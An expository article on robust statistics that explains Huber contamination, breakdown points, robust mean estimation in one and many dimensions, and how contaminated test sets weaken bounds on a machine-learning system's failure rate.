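# Huber contamination and breakdown points for statistical performance guarantees

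## Contaminated data and the breakdown point

Huber contamination is a statistical model of imperfect data in which most observations come from the distribution a statistician wants to learn about, but a fraction ε may come from anywhere. The breakdown point of a statistical method is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its result arbitrarily far from the right answer. Both ideas date back to the 1960s and belong to robust statistics, the study of how methods behave when their assumptions are slightly wrong. Statisticians devised them for estimates such as averages. The question of how bad data affects results also arises for the performance guarantees that developers attach to machine-learning systems: error bounds, certified failure rates and coverage levels (how often a set of candidate answers includes the true one).

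A statistical performance guarantee is a bound that holds at a given confidence level for data from a given distribution. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2025) gives a standard example. If n independent observations, each a list of d numbers, come from a distribution whose variance is at most 1 in every direction, then with probability at least 95% their average lies within a constant multiple of √(d/n) of the true mean. This guarantee requires every observation to come from that distribution. If even one comes from elsewhere, it can be extreme enough to move the average arbitrarily far from the true mean.

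Collecting more data does not remove the bias if the contaminated fraction stays the same. If a fraction ε of the observations has mean ν and the rest have mean μ, the sample average converges to (1−ε)μ + εν, which differs from μ by ε(ν−μ). The usual 95% interval narrows around that wrong value, and in a large enough sample it will almost never contain μ.

Bad data sources are common, and Kamath's examples range from clerical errors and slightly wrong models to deliberate data poisoning. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, give the example of an election office that collects vote shares from every constituency, a few of which have rigged their counts. The office sees only lists of proportions, and a rigged list can look like any other.

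### What the adversary can see and do

Peter Huber proposed the contamination model in 1964, in a paper on estimating the centre of a normal distribution when gross errors affect some of the measurements. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits that paper with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to hold approximately. In the general form, every observation is an independent draw from the mixture

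(1−ε)P + εQ.

Here P is the clean distribution, ε is the contamination fraction, and Q can be any distribution. Each observation is drawn from P with probability 1−ε and from Q with probability ε, and the statistician does not see which.

We can think of Q as chosen by an adversary. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), the adversary can base this choice on P and on the statistician's algorithm, but must make it before any data are drawn and can only add bad points to the clean ones.

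A wider model drops the restriction to adding. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, and the total variation ball around P contains every distribution within distance ε of P. (Other distances give other balls, some of which treat rare bad inputs very differently.) Every Huber mixture lies in the total variation ball. For an event A, the gap between the mixture and P is

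(1−ε)P(A) + εQ(A) − P(A) = ε(Q(A) − P(A)),

and the bracket on the right lies between −1 and 1.

The converse fails. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let R be uniform on the interval from ε to 1. The probabilities they give any event differ by at most ε, so R is in the ball. But a Huber mixture gives every event at least 1−ε times its clean probability, and R gives the interval from 0 to ε probability zero, so R is not a Huber mixture of P. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024), the difference is that Huber's adversary can only add to the population, not subtract from it.

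In replacement contamination, an adversary alters the sample rather than the population. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define this model, which they call strong contamination, in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*. The statistician chooses a sample size n, and n independent points are drawn from P. The adversary inspects all of them and replaces up to εn with arbitrary points. The statistician then receives the altered set without being told which points are new.

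An adversary's ability to delete points matters a good deal. Diakonikolas and Kane consider distributions on the line in which exactly one value has positive probability ε, and that value is the mean. On clean data, the mean is easy to find because it is the first value to occur twice. An adversary who can move an ε fraction of the points can move those copies elsewhere, and no trace of the mean remains. Any guarantee under contamination must therefore assume something about the shape of P.

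| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary can do | Bad points among n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber contamination | P and the method, no data | add points | random, εn on average |
| Total variation ball | P and the method, no data | add points and suppress clean ones | random, up to εn on average |
| Replacement contamination | the whole clean sample as well | replace any chosen points | at most εn |

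The ball and the replacement model are more closely related than the table suggests. If R lies within ε of P in total variation, one can draw pairs (X, Y) such that X follows P, Y follows R, and the two differ with probability at most ε. A sample of n points from R is then a sample from P with roughly εn or fewer points changed. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses this coupling to show that an adversary who sees the sample can imitate one who does not. Conversely, changing k of the n points moves the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each point, by at most k/n in total variation.

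The number of bad points is random in Huber's model but capped under replacement, so the two models don't match exactly. Bateni and Dalalyan handle this difference by doubling ε. The chance that Huber's model produces more than 2εn bad points is at most e^(−nε/3), which is below one in ten million for 1,000 observations and ε = 5%. But there is always a tiny chance that more than half the sample is bad, and when the unknown quantity is unbounded, that chance makes the expected error of every estimator infinite. Guarantees in Huber's model therefore usually hold with a stated probability, such as 95%, rather than on average.

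With that adjustment, a bound that holds against every replacement adversary also holds under Huber contamination. Conversely, an impossibility result proved under Huber contamination also applies to the stronger adversaries.

How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample depends on the task. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves, for both Huber's model and replacement, that a statistician who can solve a problem against an oblivious adversary, which doesn't see the sample, can also solve it against an adaptive one, which does, given a polynomially larger sample. For deciding which of two known distributions produced the data, *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* finds that the sample sizes needed against the two adversaries are comparable after a slight rescaling of ε. For tests of a mean, though, *The Full Landscape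 of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp separations between the two, so handling an adaptive adversary can require substantially more data.

### The breakdown point of an estimate

Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 doctoral thesis and published it in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971). Hampel (2005) explains the origin of the idea in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*. The thesis used a linear approximation to study the effect of very small contaminations, and needed some indication of the range over which the approximation holds. The simplest was the distance to the nearest point at which the estimate diverges to infinity. Hampel also acknowledges J. L. Hodges, who had written in 1967 of an estimate's "tolerance of extreme values". As a rule of thumb, Hampel reports, the linear approximation is very accurate up to about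 a quarter of the breakdown point.

The population form of the definition supposes unlimited data. Write T(P) for the value on which an estimator settles when the data come from P, and d for a distance between distributions. The breakdown point at P is

ε* = inf { ε > 0 : sup |T(R) − T(P)| = ∞, over all R with d(P, R) < ε }.

The breakdown point ε* is the smallest radius around P within which distributions can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel used the Prokhorov distance, which accounts for both small shifts in many observations (such as rounding) and gross errors in a few. Later authors often use total variation or Huber's mixtures instead. The mean has ε* = 0. If a fraction ε of the probability is placed at a point x, the mean of the mixture is (1−ε)μ + εx, which grows without limit as x does, for any ε > 0. The median has ε* = 1/2.

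In 1983 David Donoho and Huber gave a version of the breakdown point that depends only on the sample in hand, and it has become the standard reference. It has two forms. The replacement form, used in *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007), is k/n, where k is the smallest number of the n points whose replacement can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The addition form is k/(n+k), where k is the smallest number of new points that can do the same when added to the original n, and it matches Huber's adversary, who cannot remove points.

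Take the five measurements 11, 12, 14, 15 and 18. Their mean and their median are both 14.

| Points replaced | Values the mean can take | Values the median can take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 12 to 15 |
| 2 | any | 11 to 18 |
| 3 | any | any |

Replacing one of the five measurements can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/5, or 1/n for a sample of size n. After two replacements, three of the original measurements remain, and the median still lies between the smallest and largest of the originals. With three replacements, the adversary can move the median arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 3/5. For a sample of size n, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

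The addition form gives slightly different numbers. One added point ruins the mean, so its breakdown point is 1/6. Four points added at some huge value leave the median at 18, but a fifth moves it to the midpoint between 18 and the huge value, so its breakdown point is 5/10. Such differences explain some apparent disagreements in the literature. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (Chen, Gao and Ren, 2017) gives 1/(n+1) for the ordinary covariance matrix. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) reports the largest fraction that an estimator survives, which on these five measurements would be 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median.

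No estimator that shifts with the data can do better than the median. An estimator shifts with the data if adding t to every observation adds exactly t to the estimate, as a measure of location should. The proof that Davies and Gather give comes down to one trick. Add a huge t to the last three measurements:

11, 12, 14+t, 15+t, 18+t.

Three of the five points have changed. Now subtract t from everything:

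11−t, 12−t, 14, 15, 18.

Each altered sample differs from the original in only two points, yet the estimates on the two altered samples differ by exactly t. At least one of these estimates must therefore be t/2 or more from the estimate on the original data, and the adversary can make t as large as they want. When half the data have moved together, the values alone don't show which half moved.

Without the requirement that an estimator shift with the data, an estimator can have a high breakdown point and still be badly wrong. One that ignores the measurements and always returns 14 never breaks down. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) gives a less trivial example, which fits the slope of a line by least squares and then clips it to lie between −n and n. The clipped slope converges to the right value on clean data, and no contamination can send it to infinity. Its breakdown point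 is therefore 1, even though bad data can still make it wrong by an enormous amount. The paper concludes that comparing breakdown points is useful only among estimators that respect a symmetry such as shifting with the data.

Hampel disagreed. The original definition did not mention symmetry, and Hampel explicitly had correlations in mind, which have no such symmetry. Correlations lie between −1 and 1, so their breakdown cannot mean going to infinity. Measures of spread can also break down at a finite value, since a spread of zero is as uninformative as an infinite one. Davies and Gather's 2007 paper includes a sample of eleven values, five of them equal to 1.3. Changing one more value to 1.3 makes the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) zero, so this supposedly very robust measure has a breakdown point of 1/11 on that sample.

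### When a guarantee breaks down

Performance guarantees mostly concern bounded quantities. A failure rate cannot exceed 100%, and an upper bound of 100% is already vacuous, so breakdown cannot be defined as the bound becoming infinite. The definition instead needs a required level, such as an error of at most η, a failure rate of at most 5%, or a coverage of at least 90%. For each ε, one takes the best bound that holds for every distribution, or every altered sample, that the contamination model allows. The breakdown point of the guarantee is the smallest ε at which that bound is vacuous or misses the required level.

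The closest related work is *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026), which studies the smallest fraction of a sample that must be changed to move an estimate by η or more. For the median of the five measurements above, that fraction is 1/5 if η is 2, 2/5 if η is 4, and 3/5 for anything larger. The classical breakdown point is the limit as η goes to infinity. Inverting the calculation gives the largest shift that a given number of changes can cause, a finite-sample counterpart of the maximum bias. The threshold breakdown point also depends on the shape of the data. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 points, samples with heavier tails tended to reach a given deviation with less contamination, a difference the classical breakdown point does not capture.

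Ke and Avella Medina build on Zhang's 1996 definition to compute the smallest fraction of a sample that must be contaminated to flip a hypothesis test from "reject" to "accept" or back. In simulations with normal data, overturning the rejection of a zero mean took more contamination the further the true mean was from zero. Under regularity conditions, the fraction converges, as the sample grows, to the radius of the smallest total variation ball around P that contains a distribution with the opposite verdict. The breakdown point of a guarantee can be calculated the same way, with failure to meet the required level in place of a change of verdict.

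In 2005, Davies and Gather objected in advance to this sort of refinement, writing that the breakdown point would lose its simplicity if infinity were replaced by some large number. The objection has some merit, since the breakdown point now depends on η, and two analysts with different tolerances will report different values for the same estimator. It has less force for a guarantee, because the required level is already part of the statement.

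The classical breakdown point is also unreliable because anyone who knows ε can inflate it, as Dalalyan and Minasyan (2020) point out in *All-in-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*. Suppose an accurate estimator fails at 10% contamination, and a cruder one with breakdown point 1/2 replaces it whenever ε is 10% or more. The combination has breakdown point 1/2, with no gain in accuracy beyond 10%. Dalalyan and Minasyan prefer to measure the largest ε at which an estimator keeps a required rate of error. For their own estimator this is about 0.28, compared with a classical breakdown point of 0.5. Chen and colleagues had proposed a similar measure, the fraction of contamination at which the error can exceed a set level δ. They showed that an estimator with error δ under contamination ε has a breakdown point of at least ε in this sense, so knowing the error at each ε is more informative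 than knowing the classical breakdown point.

A guarantee also has to specify whether it concerns the clean distribution P or the contaminated mixture. In robust estimation the target is P, and Q is a nuisance. Diakonikolas and Kane contrast this with agnostic learning, where the learner has to fit all the data, including the bad points. For a machine-learning system, the guarantee should be about P if bad points got into the test set but users will send clean inputs, and about the mixture if users' inputs will also be contaminated.

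The choice of contamination model, and of whether contamination enters in testing or in use, can move the breakdown point from 80% to about 4%. Suppose a system must fail on at most 5% of inputs, and ignore sampling error. Evaluators see 1% failures on a test set with Huber contamination. The adversary could add successes but not remove failures, so the clean failure rate p satisfies (1−ε)p ≤ 1%, and the requirement holds until ε reaches 80%. The ceiling of one half does not apply here because a failure rate does not shift with the data. If the adversary could also remove failures, the total variation ball gives only p ≤ 1% + ε, and the guarantee breaks down at 4%. If instead the clean failure rate is known to be 1% and Huber contamination arrives in use, the adversary can make Q consist entirely of inputs on which the system fails. The failure rate on the mixture is then (1−ε) × 1% + ε,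 which passes 5% when ε is just over 4%.

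## Estimating a mean when some data are arbitrary

The mean of a normal distribution is the simplest case in which to work out a contamination guarantee in full. Suppose clean observations are normal with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and a known fraction ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution Q, as in Huber's model. One bad point can move the sample mean arbitrarily far, so the statistician reports the median, which breaks down only when half the data are bad but can be badly wrong well before then.

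### How far contamination can move the median

Take θ = 0, and write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With unlimited data, the median settles on the value m that splits the mixture (1−ε)P + εQ into equal halves. To push it as far right as possible, the adversary places all of Q beyond m. Everything below m is then clean, so

(1−ε)Φ(m) = 1/2, which gives m = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))).

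No choice of Q can push the median past m, because the clean data alone put half of the total probability below m. The same argument works on the left, so m is the median's maximum bias. Outliers anywhere beyond m produce this bias, so moving them from 10 to ten million does not change the median.

| Contamination fraction ε | Maximum bias of the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
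| 5% | 0.066 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 25% | 0.43 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 45% | 1.34 |
| 49% | 2.06 |
| 50% | infinite |

The bias is about 1.25ε for small ε and 2.4ε when ε is 40%. At 5% contamination it can reach 0.066, which is the standard error of the mean of 230 clean observations, so in a much larger sample the contamination can cause more error than sampling noise. At 40%, still short of the breakdown point, the median can be off by almost one standard deviation, or nearly 7 cm for the heights of adult men.

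Solving the formula for ε gives the breakdown point of a guarantee that the error is at most η:

ε = 1 − 1/(2Φ(η)).

A guarantee that the median's bias stays within 0.1 standard deviations fails at 7.4% contamination. A limit of 0.25 fails at 16.5%, 0.5 at 27.7%, and one full standard deviation at 40.6%. Almost all of the bias's growth to infinity happens in the last percentage point before one half. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the median's error as order √log(1/(1−2ε)) when the contamination fraction ε is near one half. This grows so slowly that the maximum bias is still only 2.88 standard deviations at 49.9% contamination. The median therefore stops being useful well before contamination reaches the classical breakdown point.

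### Why more data does not remove the error

A better estimator can't avoid this bias because, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain, an adversary can make two different clean distributions produce identical data. Suppose the true mean is either −b or b. A single mixture can arise in both cases if its density is everywhere at least (1−ε) times the larger of the two normal densities. The area under the larger of the two densities is 1 plus their total variation distance, and the mixture's total area is 1, so such a mixture exists whenever the distance is at most ε/(1−ε). Chen and colleagues use this condition for contamination models in general.

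For normal distributions centred at −b and b, the total variation distance is 2Φ(b) − 1. Setting it equal to ε/(1−ε) gives

Φ(b) = 1/(2(1−ε)),

so b is exactly the median's maximum bias. An estimator that sees this mixture must be wrong by at least b in one of the two cases, however many observations it has. Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, credit Huber's 1964 paper with the corresponding optimality result: among estimators that shift with the data, the median has the smallest maximum bias.

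A finite sample adds noise of order 1/√n, so the best possible error is of order 1/√n + ε, where "of order" ignores constant factors. The median achieves this. Quadrupling the sample halves the first term but does not change the second. A little contamination barely increases the error, because noise accounts for most of it until ε reaches about 1/√n, or 1,000 bad points in a million.

When ε is known, this bound translates directly into a confidence interval. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give

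median ± √(2.1π) (1.36/√n + ε),

which contains θ with probability at least 95% whatever Q is, provided that 1/√n + ε is small enough. (When ε is unknown, a valid interval has to be much wider.) The 1.36 comes from a standard inequality: with probability 95%, the share of observations below x is within 1.36/√n of its true probability for every x at once. Kamath sketches the rest of the proof, which allows for the contamination and then inverts Φ. Luo and Gao's formula replaces the inversion with a straight-line bound. Carrying it out exactly gives a half-width of Φ⁻¹((1/2 + 1.36/√n)/(1−ε)), which is narrower. With ε = 5%, the half-widths are as follows.

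| Observations | Usual interval for clean data | Luo and Gao's formula | Exact inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 0.070 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.13 | 0.066 |

Increasing the sample from ten thousand observations to a million makes the usual interval ten times narrower, but the interval under contamination narrows by about a third at best.

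These figures depend on the clean data being normal. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1, contamination can do more harm. For example, one quantity might always be 0, while another equals 1/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. The second has mean √ε and variance just under 1, and an adversary who contaminates the first can make it look exactly like the second. Any estimator therefore errs by at least √ε/2 in one of the two cases. At 1% contamination this is 0.05, about four times the median's maximum bias for normal data. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the unavoidable error is generally of order ε for normal data, ε√log(1/ε) when the data are known only to have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, and √ε when only the variance is bounded. In the last two cases, they use a trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values before averaging.

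*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" because no estimator converges to the truth when ε is constant, and suggests putting natural conditions on Q. One such condition is mean-shift contamination, in which each outlier is an ordinary clean draw plus an arbitrary shift. The two-case construction above then fails, because it needs a Q with no probability on one side of the midpoint, and shifted normal draws can land anywhere. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination* (2026) studies which clean distributions allow the error to go to zero under this model. Such a guarantee is useful if the outliers come from miscalibrated instruments, but it may not hold against a deliberate attacker, who has no reason to respect the condition.

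### Many dimensions

Now let each observation have d coordinates, and let the clean distribution be normal with variance 1 in every direction. The error is the straight-line distance between the estimate and the true mean. On clean data, the sample mean has error of order √(d/n).

The simplest way to extend the median to d dimensions is to take the median of each coordinate separately. An adversary can put all the outliers at one point whose coordinates are all huge. Each coordinate's median then moves by the full maximum bias, so the total error is √d times the error in one coordinate. At 5% contamination, the total error is 0.66 in 100 dimensions and 6.6 in 10,000. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d.

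John Tukey proposed a better extension in 1975. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat boundary through it. Tukey's median is the deepest point, and in one dimension it is the ordinary median. Its maximum bias follows from comparing two depths. Any boundary through the true mean leaves at least half the clean data on each side, so the true mean has depth at least (1−ε)/2. For a point at distance t from the true mean, consider the boundary at right angles to the line joining the two. Beyond it lie a clean share of (1−ε)(1−Φ(t)) and at most all the outliers. The point can only be the deepest if

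(1−ε)(1−Φ(t)) + ε ≥ (1−ε)/2, that is, if Φ(t) ≤ (1+ε)/(2(1−ε)).

Adrover and Ruiz credit Chen and Tyler with showing that an adversary can attain this limit for every d ≥ 2. The maximum bias in those dimensions is therefore Φ⁻¹((1+ε)/(2(1−ε))), which becomes infinite at ε = 1/3.

| ε | Coordinate-wise median, 100 dimensions | Tukey's median, any d ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 5% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
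| 10% | 1.40 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 4.31 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 5.66 | 1.47 |
| 1/3 | 6.74 | infinite |
| 40% | 9.67 | infinite |

The coordinate-wise median has a higher breakdown point than the Tukey median, 1/2 against 1/3, but in 100 dimensions its maximum bias is four to five times as large at every contamination level from 1% to 25%. Choosing between them by breakdown point would therefore give the wrong estimator for almost any practical purpose.

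Chen and colleagues use this pair to argue for studying accuracy and robustness together. They prove that Tukey's median has error of order √(d/n) + ε for ε below 1/5, and that no estimator can achieve a better rate. With n observations, Tukey's median tolerates about √(dn) outliers before its error rate worsens, while the coordinate-wise median tolerates only about √n. For a million observations in 100 dimensions, these limits are about 10,000 and 1,000 outliers.

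Under mild conditions, a proof that an estimator is accurate under contamination ε also gives a lower bound on its breakdown point. The converse does not hold, because an estimator such as the coordinate-wise median can have a high classical breakdown point and still be inaccurate.

Tukey's median is hard to compute. Its definition involves every direction in d-dimensional space, and finding the deepest point is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in time polynomial in n and d unless P = NP. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an alternative with the same error rate that estimates the mean along a fine grid of directions and then reconciles the estimates, but the number of directions grows exponentially with d. Kamath quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that the robust methods then available seemed unable to handle even a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns. Until 2016, statisticians had to accept either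 a running time exponential in the dimension or an error that grew with the dimension.

### Filtering

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial-time method whose error does not depend on the dimension d. The method works even under replacement contamination. Lai, Rao and Vempala published another polynomial-time method the same year, whose error grows only with √log d.

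In high dimensions, outliers can shift the sample mean a long way without any of them looking unusual. A clean point in 10,000 dimensions lies about √10,000 = 100 from the true mean. If an adversary places 5% of the data at distance 100, all in the same direction, the sample mean moves by 5, and no test based on distance from the centre will find the outliers.

The outliers are easy to see along that one direction, though. Clean points have coordinates of a few units at most, while the outliers sit at 100 and raise the variance from 1 to about 476. Diakonikolas and Kane show more generally that outliers must raise the variance along any direction in which they shift the mean. For a fraction ε of the data to move the mean by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε away on average, which adds at least ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. At 5% contamination, a shift of 0.5 adds at least 5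 to a variance that should be 1. This check can miss outliers scattered in random directions, but their effects on the mean largely cancel, so the algorithm does not have to find them.

The filter turns this observation into a procedure:

1. Discard any points that are implausibly far from the rest.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction in which the variance differs most from 1. This is an eigenvector calculation, which computers do quickly.
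3. If the difference is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, project all the points onto that direction. Find a distance T from the current mean beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution allows. The threshold is a share of 8e^(−T²/2) plus a small correction, with some slack in the distance because the current mean may itself be off.
5. Delete the points beyond that distance and return to step 2.

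The filter can safely stop when no direction has much excess variance, because outliers cannot shift the mean far without adding variance, so the mean of the remaining points must be close to the true mean. When a tail holds too many points, most of them are outliers, because the clean points have normal tails, so the filter can safely delete points there. It loses some clean points too, but in Diakonikolas and Kane's version at least two thirds of the points deleted in each round are outliers. The number of rounds is at most about d, up to logarithmic factors.

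With about d/ε² observations, again up to logarithmic factors, the error is of order ε√log(1/ε). The extra factor arises because a normal distribution has a share of roughly e^(−t²/2) beyond distance t. A fraction ε of outliers is therefore hard to distinguish from clean points out to about t = √(2 log(1/ε)), and at that distance they shift the mean by about εt. The factor √log(1/ε) is small, at 1.7 for 5% contamination and 2.6 for 0.1%. Diakonikolas and Kane report that a more elaborate but still efficient filter achieves the optimal order ε when the adversary can only add points. Under replacement contamination, they report that any algorithm that uses the data only through estimated averages, as most known methods do, needs more than polynomial time to improve on ε√log(1/ε).

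The guarantee also depends on conditions that Diakonikolas and colleagues place on the clean points. No clean point can be too far out, the share of clean points beyond any flat boundary must be close to the share under a normal distribution, and their mean and their variance in every direction must be within ε of the true values. A large enough normal sample meets all these conditions with high probability. The theorem also holds only for ε below a small, unspecified constant, so its breakdown point is unknown.

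Knowing the covariance is the most demanding of these assumptions. The filter detects outliers by variance above 1, but if the clean data might have variance 6 in some direction, outliers that raise it from 1 to 6 can go undetected. When both mean and covariance are unknown but the data are normal, Diakonikolas and colleagues take differences between paired observations. These have mean zero whatever θ is, so they can be used to estimate the covariance before the mean, although pairing doubles the contaminated fraction. This requires a sample of order d²/ε² instead of d/ε². Without normality, Diakonikolas and Kane show that a filter which needs only a bound σ² on the variance has error of order σ√ε, the best possible under that assumption.

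The original algorithm was also impractical. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a direct implementation removed no outliers in many realistic settings because its thresholds were too conservative. After adjustments, the method scaled to hundreds of dimensions. The main directions of variation in genetic data from Europeans trace out a map of Europe, and the adjusted method recovered this map from a contaminated sample.

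### Recent advances

Many later methods reduce the weight of suspicious points instead of deleting them. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026) analyse four such algorithms in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*. At each step, the algorithm finds the direction of greatest excess variance and reduces the weight of the points that contribute most to it. A cap on each point's weight limits the total weight removed to a chosen fraction, set slightly above ε.

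These algorithms improve on the 2016 guarantee in two ways. First, they adapt to the tails of the clean data. If the p-th moment is bounded for some p of at least 2, the contamination error is of order ε^(1−1/p), which ranges from √ε for heavy tails to nearly ε for light ones, and the user does not have to supply p or the bound. Second, the sampling error depends on the effective rank instead of on d. The effective rank is the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, and it can be far smaller than d when the data vary mostly along a few directions.

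The guarantee requires the removed fraction to stay below 1/3. Oliveira and colleagues saw the same threshold in simulations of all four algorithms, and Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had earlier shown that above this threshold, methods of this type can settle arbitrarily far from the best weighting. The full rate also requires the covariance to be known or equal in all directions. A general unknown covariance adds an error of order √ε times the largest standard deviation in any direction, and Oliveira and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient algorithm can avoid it.

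When ε is known, error bounds like these also give confidence regions. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, use a ball around Tukey's median with radius of order √(d/n) + ε, and note that a polynomial-time estimator can serve as the centre instead. They consider the known-ε problem well understood, both statistically and computationally. But someone certifying a real system would also need the constants, which this radius omits. Adrover and Ruiz examine a version of the bound for Tukey's median with explicit constants. Its sampling term is about 360√((d+1)/n), and the bound is vacuous unless that term is below 1/2. In 100 dimensions, this requires more than 52 million observations, even with no contamination.

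## Bounding a failure rate from a contaminated test set

How much a contaminated test set still reveals about a failure rate depends mainly on whether the adversary can hide failures.

Suppose an evaluator runs a system on 3,000 independent test cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a record is (1−p)^3000. This chance falls below 5% once p passes 0.0998%, so the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Now suppose that up to ε = 1% of the test data may be contaminated. The certificate should still cover the clean failure rate. (Bad inputs that reach the system in use are a separate problem.)

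### One record, three adversaries

Under Huber contamination, an adversary who wants the system to look good adds only cases that it passes. Each recorded case is still clean with probability 0.99, so it fails with probability 0.99p. The all-pass record limits this probability to 0.0998%, so

p ≤ 0.0998% / 0.99 ≈ 0.101%.

The certificate is as strong as one from 2,970 clean passes, so the adversary has only wasted 30 of the evaluator's test cases.

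An adversary who can choose any distribution in the total variation ball can also remove failures. Moving 1% of the probability from failures to passes lowers the recorded failure rate from p to p − 1%, so the bound becomes

p ≤ 0.0998% + 1% ≈ 1.1%.

A system that fails on 1% of inputs could pass every test indefinitely.

Under replacement contamination, the adversary sees the results and can change up to 30 of them, so it can turn any clean sample with 30 or fewer failures into a perfect record. The evaluator's upper bound is therefore the largest failure rate p at which 3,000 clean cases would still have a 5% chance of producing 30 or fewer failures, which is about 1.35%. This is higher than the total variation bound because the adversary acts after seeing the number of failures. If p is 1.2%, an adversary who must act before the draw can lower the failure rate only to 0.2%, which leaves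 about a 0.25% chance of a perfect record. Acting after the draw raises that chance to about 18%, because the clean sample averages 36 failures but has 30 or fewer about 18% of the time.

The next table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from the same all-pass record for other values of ε.

| ε | Huber contamination | Total variation ball | Replacement contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
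| 0.1% | 0.100% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 1% | 0.101% | 1.1% | 1.35% |
| 5% | 0.105% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 0.111% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 0.200% | 50.1% | 51.5% |

Contamination of 0.1% by an adversary who can hide failures raises the bound on the failure rate as much as contamination of 50% by one who can only add cases, as in Huber's model. Narrowing ε from 5% to 1% lowers the bound very little in Huber's model, but ruling out hidden failures lowers the bound at ε = 1% by a factor of 11 to 13.

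If the requirement is a failure rate of at most 1%, the guarantee breaks down at about 90% contamination in Huber's model, at 0.9% in the total variation ball, and at 0.7% (21 changed results) under replacement. With 30,000 passes instead of 3,000, the bounds at ε = 1% become 0.010% in Huber's model, 1.01% in the total variation ball, and 1.10% under replacement. As the number of passes grows with no failures, the Huber bound goes to zero for any ε below 1, while the other two go to ε, so more testing cannot bring them below the contamination level.

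The evaluator should ask how bad data could have entered the test set. Padding the set with easy or duplicated cases only dilutes the failures, whereas dropping the runs that crashed can remove them. An automated grader that wrongly passes up to 1% of all cases can also remove failures from the count, since every case it wrongly passes is a failure.

### The general bounds

The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski worked out the general version of this calculation in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992), later published as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995). They give each observation a true value, an erroneous value and a hidden switch that determines which one the analyst sees. The analyst knows only that the switch selects the erroneous value with probability at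 most ε.

In the contaminated sampling model, which is Huber's model, whether a value is replaced by an error is independent of the true value. In the corrupted sampling model, it can depend on the true value in any way, so errors can fall on exactly the cases where they do the most harm.

Let p be the true probability of some event, such as a failure, and let q be the probability of recording it. Under contaminated sampling, q equals (1−ε)p plus ε times an unknown number between 0 and 1. Setting that number to 1 and then to 0 gives

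(q−ε)/(1−ε) ≤ p ≤ q/(1−ε).

Under corrupted sampling, the recorded value is the true one with probability at least 1−ε, so the two probabilities differ by at most ε:

q−ε ≤ p ≤ q+ε.

Both ranges are cut off at 0 and 1. Horowitz and Manski prove that they are tight: every value inside them is compatible with the recorded distribution, so no analysis of the same data can narrow them without a further assumption. For the all-pass record, q is at most 0.0998% with 95% confidence. Substituting this value into the upper limits gives the 0.101% and 1.1% above.

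Their example is household income in the United States in 1989. The Census Bureau did not interview 4.5% of the sampled households and got incomplete answers from 8% of the people in the rest, and it filled the gaps with imputed incomes. At most 12.1% of households could therefore have an imputed figure. In the published data, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. If non-response is unrelated to income, the true share lies between 44.8% and 58.6%. If it may depend on income, the share lies between 39.4% and 63.6%, a range less than twice as wide. The choice of model matters far more for a rare event, because dividing a small q by 1−ε barely changes it, whereas adding ε can make it many times larger.

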